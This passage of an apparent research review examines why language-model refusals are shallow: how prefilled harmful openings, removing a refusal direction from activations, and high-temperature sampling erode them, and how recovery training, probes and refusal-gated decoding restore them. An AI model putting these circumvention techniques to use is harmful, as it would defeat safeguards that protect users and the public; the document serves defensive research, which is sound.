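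Training in the opposite direction also provides some evidence. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the loss and gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's refusals disappeared very quickly. We would expect this if most of the gradient comes from tokens to which the model assigns low probability, because after safety training those tokens are mostly at the beginning of a harmful answer.

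### A different opening is often still a refusal

Refusal does not seem to depend on a stock phrase, since a model that begins without one usually still doesn't comply. In the Qwen2.5-7B data on refusal phrases described earlier, at least 88% of the answers at T = 2 that began without a stock phrase were refusals or, occasionally, broken text.

The first factor in the product should therefore be the total probability of all openings that lead to compliance, whatever their wording. Many openings don't commit the model either way. Under the labelling rules that Howard and colleagues used, the first declining clause can appear anywhere in an answer, and their example is a sentence that starts by offering help with writing and then declines to write fake reviews. In a sentence like this, the choice between complying and refusing comes several tokens in. It is fair to say that most refusals are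 decided in the first few tokens, but there is no sharp cutoff.

Lyu and colleagues found that even an answer that begins as a refusal can turn harmful later. Their explanation predicts this, because a model that tends to continue whatever it has started will also continue a harmful passage that starts partway through an answer.

Newer models still have this weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 mostly stop refusing once a harmful answer is well under way. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing further into harmful answers than most, so the depth of refusal varies between models, and training can extend it. The models' internal states still distinguished harmful text from harmless text after the refusals had stopped, so the models apparently fail to act on information they still have.

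### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model's first words belong to its chain of thought, not its reply. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained to imitate its output. The vast majority of sampled answers began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright" instead of a stock refusal, even when the model went on to refuse. The first token still mattered a great deal. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word cut the rate of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in a Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a Qwen-based one. Longer safety phrases of up to eight tokens did no better overall.

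Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether refusal is determined before reasoning starts in four open models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five chains of thought at T = 0.6, then five answers from each chain. If refusal were determined before the reasoning, answers from different chains would agree as often as answers from the same chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain agreed more often. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

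To find where in the chain this happens, they kept its first few sentences and sampled the rest again. In a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the first sentence was often enough to determine whether the model complied. For one request, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually. This may be because OpenAI trained that model to reason about written safety policies, while the distilled model only learned to imitate another model's reasoning, but the models also differ in size. The 32 prompts tested for each model were chosen because different chains led to opposite outcomes, so they don't show how decisions form on a typical harmful request.

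Other evidence suggests that even models like GPT-OSS often decide very early whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Across GPT-OSS, Phi, OLMo and Qwen models, the probe predicted refusal or compliance with an AUROC of at least 0.85. Given one refused and one answered request, it would tell which was which at least 85% of the time.

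These results are compatible. A probe can do well across a whole set of requests because most are clearly acceptable or clearly not, and the prompt alone is enough to tell which. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose requests for which the prompt was not enough, and these are also the requests where changing the temperature is most likely to change the outcome. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also reports that explicit reasoning can change GPT-OSS's refusals, so an early prediction may not match the final decision.

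Researchers disagree about where refusal breaks down when a reasoning model complies. Yang and colleagues found that an internal refusal signal drops at the first generated token. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that in poorly aligned models the signal stays high during the reasoning and collapses in the last few tokens before the reply. They found little or no collapse in better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking. Both groups tested distilled versions of R1, including the same Llama-based model, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation. But Yang and colleagues measured the signal using directions taken from ordinary chat models, while Yin and colleagues used a trained probe. It is hard to say which position matters more until someone compares the two measures on the same answers.

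KL divergence from the base model also indicates how far into an answer the effect of safety training extends. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety and found that this divergence stayed high throughout its answers to safety prompts but low on general ones, so the effect doesn't have to be concentrated in the first words. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that, in a very small Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning, unsafe answers had a lower average divergence from the base model than safe ones. This is consistent with unsafe answers being a return to the base model's behavior, but it doesn't show at which token the return begins.

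Training can also move the decisive tokens without spreading its effect over the whole reply. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The divergence between the models before and after this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe in every case, even before the training. This closely resembles the experiment with refusing openings, except that it used an explicit decision instead of an apology.

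## Whether refusal sits in one place in the network or is spread across it

Qi and colleagues called safety alignment shallow because training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Researchers also call refusal shallow when it depends on only a few of the network's layers, or on only a few directions in its activations, the numbers the network computes to predict the next token. These properties are separate, since a network could use every layer to choose the first word of a refusal but none to keep refusing afterwards, or use a single direction to control a whole page of refusal. Evidence that refusal is shallow in one sense therefore doesn't show whether it is shallow in another, or whether a higher temperature will break it.

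### The refusal direction

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token of the text. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them, so each vector is a running total of the layers' outputs. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which work on each position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into logits for the next token.

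A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of the vector's entries. To find one for refusal, researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, do the same for prompts that it answers, and subtract:

r = (mean for refused prompts − mean for answered prompts) / (length of the difference)

This is the difference-in-means direction. It captures every average difference between the two groups, including their topics, so its meaning depends on the prompts chosen. The amount of r in an activation x is the dot product x · r. Adding the direction turns x into x + αr, where α sets the strength, and tests whether the direction can cause a refusal. Removing it turns x into x − (x · r)r and tests whether refusals depend on it.

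Adding a signal and removing it can seem to give contradictory results, because a signal can be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it. Suppose a network computes two harm signals, a and b, and refuses when a + b is above 1. If both signals are 2 for a harmful prompt, removing either one leaves a total of 2, so the model still refuses. If both are 0 for a harmless prompt, adding 2 to either one causes a refusal. One direction still decides the outcome, the diagonal along which a and b rise together. Removing it from the harmful prompt takes both signals to 0, and the model answers.

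### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues proposed the single-direction account of refusal in 2024. In the open chat models they studied, suppressing one direction inhibited refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that several independent directions can have both effects, and researchers have since mostly studied how these results fit together.

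Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crime, and others concerned requests that were too vague to answer or asked for something the model can't do. Each kind gave a different direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions (1 if identical, 0 if at right angles) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0.

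Adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect on Gemma. The test used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, and the unaltered model refused half of each. With a direction added, it refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Some led to warnings about illegality, and others to short statements of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

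These rates are so close to 100% that they would hide most differences between the directions. At lower strengths, refusals in both groups still rose together, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism. In Qwen-7B, however, the direction for incomplete requests left the two rates at 50% and 47%, about where they had started.

Removing directions gave a less uniform result. On Gemma, removing any one of the eleven single-category directions turned at most 14% of refusals into non-refusals, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories turned 81%. The mixed direction also had a larger effect than any single-category one on Llama-3-8B (70%) and Qwen-7B (87%). This resembles the invented network, where several signals feed a decision that one well-placed direction can undo. Joad and colleagues say that safety-style refusals collapse when the general safety direction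 is removed, which is hard to reconcile with their result on Gemma, where removing it changed only 1.8% of the refusals in the common test pool.

The single-direction account fails most clearly on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing a direction measured at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of held-out refusals into coherent non-refusals. Removing a direction measured at the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing a third direction, averaged over the reasoning, stopped refusals in 88% of cases, but the model wrote nonsense instead.

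That rules out only three candidate directions. Still, the same general approach eliminated refusals of harmful requests in two smaller models, cutting them from 57.5% to 0 in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 100% to 0 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B it only cut them from 90% to 47.5%. GPT-OSS may be harder to change because it reasons before it answers. If its reasoning already contains an argument for refusing, that argument can influence every later token.

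A refusal signal can be simple to remove even when many parts of the network produce it, as in OLMo-3. The most important attention head accounted for 11.7% of what the heads specifically contributed to the refusal direction. The top ten accounted for 45%, and reaching 80% took 67 heads. Multilayer perceptrons supplied 38% of the total written to the direction. The top ten heads were spread over layers 11 to 16 of 32. The measurement was at layer 16, so it couldn't have detected contributions from later layers.

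Even "removing the direction" can mean different things. The complete removal in OLMo-3 changed the model's weights. In the same paper, removing the refusal direction from the activations at a single layer instead raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused, all in coherent text. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions, so the refusal direction clearly mattered. One possible reason for the mixed result is that removal sets the signal to zero, which may not be its value on prompts the model answers.

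| Method | What a positive result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training a probe on activations | Information about refusal is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Comparing two directions | Two kinds of refusal shift the activations similarly | What either direction does |
| Adding a direction | The signal can cause refusal | Whether ordinary refusals need it |
| Removing a direction | The tested refusals need it, if the text stays coherent | Which components produce it |
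| Swapping part of the activations between matched requests | That part carries a difference that affects the outcome | Whether other requests use the same part |

### Refusals with different reasons

Models also refuse questions when they don't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contained a prompt the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one it should refuse for safety, and a closely matched version of each that it should answer. For example, the two prompts to be refused might both ask for a phone number, one for a person who doesn't exist and the other for a real person whose number is private. This matching keeps differences in topic and wording from dominating the comparison.

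In three models, and in versions of them with extra refusal training, the two refusal directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a remainder, and report a length of 0.92 to 0.95 for the shared part. This length restates the first result, because it is the cosine of half the angle between the directions, and it would be 0.71 even if they were at right angles. A separate test with probes is better evidence of overlap, because shared information distinguished refused from answered prompts much better than information specific to one kind of refusal.

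Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first triggers refusal and the model then specifies the reason. The data fit this explanation, but the study kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so it may describe clear refusals better than borderline ones.

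In a smaller experiment, Khindkar and Povarova (2026, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*) found a similar separation between whether a model refuses and how it words the refusal. They studied harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. When they added the direction for harmful requests to the questions about the model, which Gemma-2-9B already refused, it still refused more than 80% of them, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect on wording.

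All three of these studies included Gemma-2-9B, yet they give very different pictures of how similar its refusal directions are.

| Study | Refusals compared | Prompts per group | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Knowledge and safety, matched for topic and form | 213 | 0.71 | 45° |
| Joad and colleagues | Eleven categories | 32 | Typically 0.4 to 0.6 | 53° to 66° |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Harmful requests and questions about the model | 10 | 0.25 | 75° |

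The disagreement can't come from the model, so most of it must come from the prompts and methods. Matching the topics removes a difference unrelated to refusal, which makes the directions look more alike. Son and colleagues also report the layer with the highest similarity, while the others used layer 20. Small samples have the opposite effect, because random errors in two estimated directions usually make them look less alike. With ten prompts per group and 3,584 dimensions, many different directions separate the groups perfectly, as Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge.

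A cosine of 0.5 is also hard to interpret at the end of the prompt, where these studies measure refusal, because activations there vary along few dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* estimates 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, using a measure that equals 10 when the variation is spread evenly over ten dimensions. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can have a high cosine by chance. For random directions with the same spread as the real activations, one pair in twenty had a cosine above 0.41 in OLMo-3 and above 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments that add or remove directions are therefore more informative than the cosines.

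Models differ even when studied with the same method, as the results for OLMo-3 and Llama show. Results also depend on how a study defines success. The third GPT-OSS direction removes 88% of refusals if any non-refusal counts, but almost none if the answer must be coherent. I would put the most weight on the modest conclusion that many models have a strong shared refusal signal, that several kinds of input feed it, and that how much of the behaviour depends on it varies with the model.

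### Which layers matter

Son and colleagues found that the knowledge and safety directions were most alike a quarter to halfway through the network and differed markedly only in the last few layers. Their measure of the difference isn't adjusted for the size of the activations, which usually grows through a network, so it may exaggerate how late the split occurs. But the late layers do seem to affect wording. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words like "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words about law and privacy from words about what is currently available.

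Howard and colleagues tracked the wording of refusals in Qwen2.5-7B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show the top predicted token there. In 17 refusals of harmful requests, "sorry" was never the top prediction at layer 18 of 28, but by layer 23 it was the top prediction in all of them. They point out that the layer where a word becomes the top prediction may not be the layer where refusal is determined.

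Other results show that the layer at which refusal is determined differs between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* replaced activations from a harmful request with those from a matched milder one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this weakened the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but no longer had a clear effect at layer 16. In OLMo-3, it still weakened the signal at layer 16, so refusal appears to be determined later in that model. The location may also depend on the topic. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) reports that refusals on political topics are concentrated in deeper layers, spread over many dimensions and separable from refusals of harmful requests.

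In the swapping experiments, "shallow" has another meaning, which is that refusals use little of the model's knowledge. In OLMo-3, swapping in broad moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of that on its refusals, about as much as a single harm signal did. The refusal result is based on 42 pairs of requests, and a related estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal is compatible with no difference. In Llama, the broader moral content affected refusals about as strongly as judgements.

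### What this means for temperature

Temperature is applied after the last layer, so it doesn't change h, the final normalized activation at the position where the model chooses its first token. Let w₁ and w₂ be the output weights for a refusing token and a complying one. The logit gap between them is (w₁ − w₂) · h, and temperature divides this gap by T. However many layers and directions contributed to h, they affect the choice between these tokens only through the gap. Temperature can't reverse the sign of the gap, but removing a direction changes h and can reverse it, which would make compliance the likelier choice even under greedy decoding.

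Two hypothetical models illustrate that these are different weaknesses. Model A has a gap of 10 that comes entirely from one direction, while Model B has a gap of 4 that comes equally from 50 directions.

| Chance of the complying token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, T = 1 | 0.005% | 1.8% |
| Unaltered, T = 2 | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| One direction removed, T = 1 | 50% | 1.9% |

Model A has the more fragile internal structure, but Model B is far more sensitive to temperature. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B appear in both kinds of study, which allows a rough comparison of real models. Removing one direction eliminated all of Qwen's refusals and about half of Llama's, while sampling at T = 2 eliminated similar shares, 9% and 8%. This gives no sign that dependence on one direction makes refusals more sensitive to temperature, though two models with different truncation settings can't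 establish a general rule. Likewise, the failure to remove refusal from GPT-OSS with a single direction doesn't show that its refusals would survive a high temperature.

Howard and colleagues could predict whether a model's greedy answer would be a refusal before any of the answer was sampled. They used a simple probe trained on the activation at the last token of the prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 in all seven models, so it almost never ranked an answered prompt above a refused one. They also used the 500 test prompts to help choose the layer, which may inflate the score slightly.

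A probe can predict refusals this accurately even if sampling often overturns them. Suppose the logit gap between refusing and complying is 1 on every prompt, favouring refusal on the refused prompts and compliance on the answered ones. A probe that read the gap would have a perfect AUROC, but the model would still choose the complying token on 27% of the refused prompts at T = 1 and on 38% at T = 2. AUROC doesn't capture this because it measures only whether the probe ranks refused prompts above answered ones, not the size of the gap on each prompt. It would be useful to know whether prompts near the probe's boundary are the ones whose refusals disappear at high temperature.

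After the first token, temperature can indirectly affect the network's computation, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. Howard and colleagues examined this in Qwen2.5-7B, using 91 harmful prompts whose greedy answers opened with a familiar refusal. At T = 2, 57% of the sampled answers began with the same four tokens as the greedy answer, so their activations over those tokens also matched.

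The other 43% left the greedy opening within four tokens. Some of these (19% of all answers) still matched a known refusal opening, and the rest (24%) did not. Many of that 24% were probably still refusals, since this model often refuses without a stock phrase at T = 2.

To see what changed inside the network, Howard and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They tracked two features associated with refusal over the first four tokens of answers to harmful prompts. One was active at 32.7% of these positions at T = 1 and 28.9% at T = 2, while the other fell from 48.7% to 41.4%. Comparable features unrelated to refusal hardly changed.

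The features weaken in response to a different token that has already been sampled, so their weakening doesn't show that high temperature itself reduces the model's tendency to refuse. The features may also partly reflect wording. The second feature was active at 56.1% of positions when an answer repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26.3% when it used a different but still recognizable refusal opening. The share of answers in which this feature appeared at least once stayed near 79% at every temperature tested.

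Depth in tokens is therefore the kind of depth most directly relevant to flattening, because temperature acts once at every token. After an unusual first word, the original request is still part of the input, and the model can return to a refusal if its distribution over later tokens favours one strongly enough. Layers and directions matter only through the logit gaps they produce at each token. Measuring these gaps for each prompt, both at the start of the answer and after an unusual opening, would reveal more about how a model behaves at T = 2 than counting the layers or directions involved in refusal.

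## Training and decoding methods that keep refusals stable

Ordinary refusal training makes a model unlikely to start complying with a harmful request, but does little to change what it writes once it has started. Developers can also train the model to return to refusing if it starts to comply, and that protection stays in the weights at any temperature. Another option is to change the decoding software so that it never applies a high temperature to a request the model would refuse. This requires no retraining, but it works only when people use that software.

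### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues trained a model on what they call safety recovery examples. Each example has a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that interrupts the answer, often in the middle of a sentence. The training minimises

α · E[−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where E is an average over the examples. The first term makes the refusal more probable after the harmful start. It scores only the refusal's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful start itself. The second term uses harmless instructions x′ with the answers y′ that the model gave before this training, which keeps its ordinary behaviour in place. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. In half of the draws k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100.

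The extra training used only 256 harmful requests and started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer before and after the extra training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
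| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Usefulness fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

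This experiment is the closest thing to a causal test of the idea that shallow training makes refusals fragile. The KL divergence measurements show only that shallow training and fragile refusals can occur in the same model. Here the researchers deepened the training, and most of the fragility went away. Divergence from the base model also rose at the later tokens of harmful answers, so the training affected the part of the answer it was meant to.

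However, this test doesn't isolate the model's ability to return to a refusal after it starts to comply. Half of the draws were ordinary refusals, which may also have made complying openings rarer. A control model trained with k always at 0 would help separate the two effects.

Lyu and colleagues later ran nearly that comparison on the same model, but without varying the temperature. They supplied the first 25 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model failed to recover in 75% to 84% of cases after extra training on ordinary refusals alone, and in 4% to 21% after training on recovery examples. Recovery from a harmful start therefore depends on seeing harmful starts in training. Nobody seems to have shown that this training also explains why refusals stay stable when decoding varies.

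Qi and colleagues also tested only one model, from 2023. Their decoding results combine changes in temperature, top-k and top-p, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement would remain at a temperature of 2.

### Training along the whole answer

Flattening the output distribution gives a model a chance to abandon a refusal at any token, including those well past the opening. But recovery examples teach the model to return to refusing only when the harmful text comes at the start of the response. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a harmful passage partway through a refusal, the model trained on recovery examples continued the harmful text in 18% to 34% of cases.

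Their own method looks for the places where a model is worst at turning back. For each request, it tries a 50-token harmful passage at 32 random positions in a refusal and scores each position as

Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful text, R is the same average for the most likely of four short refusals, and Φ is H minus R. If the harmful tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 and the refusal tokens 0.1, Φ is ln 5, or about 1.6. The method finds the position with the highest Φ and trains the model to refuse from that position.

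This cut the failures in the middle of a refusal to between 3% and 6%. At the start of an answer it did no better than recovery examples, and on Gemma-2-9B it did somewhat worse. The scoring was crude, because any continuation with a listed refusal phrase in its first 50 tokens counted as safe. The training uses similar refusal phrases, so the model may partly have learned to produce the phrases that count as safe. Lyu and colleagues describe the method as only a first step.

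Reinforcement learning can target the same weakness. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, argue that a model's internal signal of harmful intent fades as it writes. They trained a probe to detect harmful requests from Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations at the end of the request, where it was more than 98% accurate. Its accuracy fell almost to chance after the response was forced to begin with a few compliant words.

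That can be true even though Zhang and colleagues found that internal states still separate harmful from harmless text after refusals have stopped. A probe trained at one position may fail at a later one because the information is still present but encoded along a different direction.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a better probe on many versions of each request, with different openings and partial answers, so that it would respond to intent and ignore wording. Next they had the model write several continuations from a harmful start and rewarded those that scored above the group's average. Each token costs

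max(0, cosine similarity to the original harmful intent − τ)

and the costs add up over the answer. With τ at 0.2 and a similarity of 0.7, 40 harmful tokens cost 20 points, while stopping after ten costs 5. A second reward for general quality keeps the model from avoiding the cost by writing nothing.

A model could also lower this penalty by representing harmful text in a way that the probe misses. That seems not to have been the main effect, since harmful answers became rarer. Among answers forced to open with compliance, the harmful share fell from 51% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27% to 0% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. No score in mathematics, coding or truthfulness fell by more than 1.6 points, but those tests wouldn't detect extra refusals of harmless requests.

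### Training with the refusal signal missing

A model that relies on one refusal direction can be trained to refuse without it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured the direction once and then removed it at random during refusal training. Their method selects each layer with probability ½, and each token position within a selected layer with probability ½, so it removes the direction at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token position. The training data also included recovery examples with 20 to 25 harmful tokens.

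They then removed the refusal direction completely. Llama-3-8B trained on the recovery examples alone gave harmful answers to 77.7% of requests. Adding random removal to the training cut this to 0.2% in one set of results and 3.3% in another. Llama-2-7B was harder to protect and still gave harmful answers to 36.9% of requests. In Mistral-7B, requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

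Removing the direction more during training led to more mistaken refusals. Llama-3-8B refused 20% of harmless prompts that sound risky when training never removed the direction, 28.5% when training removed it with the recommended probability of ½, and 49.5% when training removed it everywhere. Its score for general conversation also fell, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

This training might also help a model keep refusing at higher temperatures. Suppose it makes the model keep a logit gap of 7 between refusing and complying when half of its refusal signal is missing. With the whole signal present, the gap might be nearer 14, and compliance at T = 2 would fall from 2.9% to 0.09%. But the gap may not grow in proportion to the signal, and Xie and colleagues don't include temperature changes among their attacks.

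### The one successor tested under varied sampling

Of the papers on these later training methods, only the one by Ma and colleagues reports a test of varied sampling settings. Its models state a decision before they reply. Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 when the stated decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. A simple rule can check this, so the training needs no judge. The method makes one early decision very firm rather than spreading safety along the answer.

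The test used 12 sampled answers to each of 104 plain harmful requests, over a range of temperatures, top-p and top-k values. It compared the trained models with the same models given only the instruction to state a decision. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B occasionally switched from refusing to complying, and about two-thirds of those switched answers were harmful. The trained versions almost never switched to complying. One form of Qwen3-8B changed its label in 20% to 30% of samples, but always between "refuse" and "safe-redirect".

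The result is encouraging, but the test left little room for improvement because, even without training, at most 9% of the requests received a harmful answer in any of the 12 samples. The test also varied temperature and truncation together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of flattening.

On XSTest, the trained Llama model refused 20.4% of the harmless prompts, up from 10.0% for the original model, and the trained Qwen model refused 26.4%, up from 7.2%. Because the trained models' decisions are firm, a higher temperature would rarely turn one of these mistaken refusals into an answer.

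### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, uses the fact that the first few tokens of a greedy answer usually reveal whether it will be a refusal. It handles each request as follows:

1. The software processes the prompt and stores the result, so that it doesn't have to repeat this work.
2. It adds the most probable next token and compares the text so far with a list of refusal openings. The text passes if it could still grow into one of them, or if it already starts with one. "I" passes, for example, because many refusals start that way.
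3. If the text fails, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the user's chosen temperature.
4. If the text keeps passing, greedy decoding continues to the end and the user receives the greedy refusal.

The software discards the greedy tokens because otherwise every answer would begin in the model's most predictable way, even if the temperature were raised afterwards. The choice between the two routes depends only on the prompt, so an answer that the gate lets through has exactly the same distribution as it would without the gate.

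The list combines standard refusal openings with 2 to 20 openings learned for each model. A learned opening qualified only if at least 98% of the responses that began with it in the training sample were refusals.

At T = 2, the gate raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, compared with 96.8% for ordinary sampling at T = 1. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. Repeating a request doesn't help a user once the gate has recognised a refusal, but rewording the request produces a new greedy decision.

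The typical delay on prompts that the model answers was only 2.2% to 4.3%, because most answers fail the comparison almost immediately. Llama-3.1-8B needed an average of 1 to 1.5 extra tokens. Writing a complete greedy answer before sampling took nearly twice as long as ordinary sampling and did not preserve any additional refusals.

Most of the remaining losses come from refusals whose wording isn't on the list. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate missed 20.3% of refusals and sampled those prompts at T = 2. About a fifth of the resulting answers were no longer refusals, for an overall loss of 4.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gate missed only 2.5% of refusals, but about two-fifths of the resulting answers were no longer refusals, for an overall loss of 1.1%.

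Howard and colleagues tried a more lenient gate that also follows a refusal when it is a likely alternative to the greedy token. On Llama's WildJailbreak prompts, this gate raised preservation from 98.5% to 99.3%. But the share of XSTest prompts that the model handled correctly fell from 90.9% to 88.0%, so they kept the stricter gate.

Another version first runs the probe that predicts refusals from the last token of the prompt. If the probe clearly predicts a refusal, the software returns the greedy answer, and if it clearly predicts an answer, the software starts sampling immediately. Only uncertain prompts go through the comparison with refusal openings. This cut the delay to 0.5% or less with similar accuracy, although the researchers calculated the activations in advance for six of the seven models.

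The gate preserves mistaken refusals as well as correct ones, but it still raised the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B handled correctly at T = 2 by 1 to 2 percentage points in each collection.

All of these results are for models that answer without reasoning first. A reasoning model usually opens with words such as "Okay", which would fail the comparison immediately even if a refusal came later. The software would have to generate the whole chain of reasoning greedily before it could detect a refusal, which would remove most of the speed advantage. The version that reads activations might work better, because early activations predict many of these models' refusals.

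### Compared with separate classifiers

A safety classifier can also flag prompts that are too risky to answer at a high temperature. Howard and colleagues tested three: LlamaGuard-4 from Meta, Shieldstral from Mistral AI, and TPC, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations. The main model answered flagged prompts greedily. The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from Howard and colleagues' results. "Still sampled" is the share of prompts still answered at the high temperature, among those the model did not refuse under greedy decoding.

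| Method | Refusals preserved at T = 2, WildJailbreak | Still sampled, WildJailbreak | Still sampled, JailbreakBench | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90.6% | 100% | 100% | none |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 4.5% to 18.7% |
| Shieldstral | 97.0% | 85.6% | 53.9% | 1.1% to 3.1% |
| TPC | 97.1% | 83.6% | 33.4% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 2.2% to 4.3% |

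Shieldstral and TPC preserve about as many refusals as the gate, but they divert far more prompts that the model would have answered. The difference is largest on JailbreakBench, where each harmful request has a harmless counterpart. Judging by the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered 96 of these prompts under greedy decoding, about 87 of them harmless, and TPC diverted 72 of the 96.

In this experiment, a diverted prompt still gets an answer. The user loses the variety of high-temperature sampling, which hardly matters for a single fact but does matter to someone who wants ten different stories. Blocking every flagged prompt would be much worse for users, because they would get no answer.

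The comparison also favors the gate because it measures agreement with the model's own greedy decisions. Those decisions can be wrong, so the gate adds no protection when the model answers a harmful prompt under greedy decoding. A classifier that blocks harmful requests or answers could stop some of these failures, so a company has good reason to use both. But LlamaGuard-4 and Shieldstral must be kept in memory alongside the main model, and in the experiment each needed a second graphics processor.

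Other decoding methods change the probabilities themselves. Howard and colleagues describe one called SafeDecoding, which shifts the probabilities for the first few tokens towards those of a safety-tuned version of the model. This could help the model refuse harmful prompts it would otherwise answer, but it can also alter its answers to harmless ones.

### Who controls the decoder

A company that hosts a model can limit the temperature, run a gate or check the finished answers. Limiting the temperature is the simplest, but it prevents only the loss of refusals caused by flattening. Across the seven models, limiting it to T = 1 would still lose more refusals on average than using the gate at T = 2. Greedy decoding for everyone would prevent nearly all of these losses, but it would also remove nearly all variety from the answers.

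Several leading hosted models already run at a fixed temperature, according to the gateways' accounts described earlier. Those accounts show which requests fail but don't explain why the companies fixed the temperature. They may have done it for safety, or for quality, since one badly chosen token can make a long chain of reasoning go wrong.

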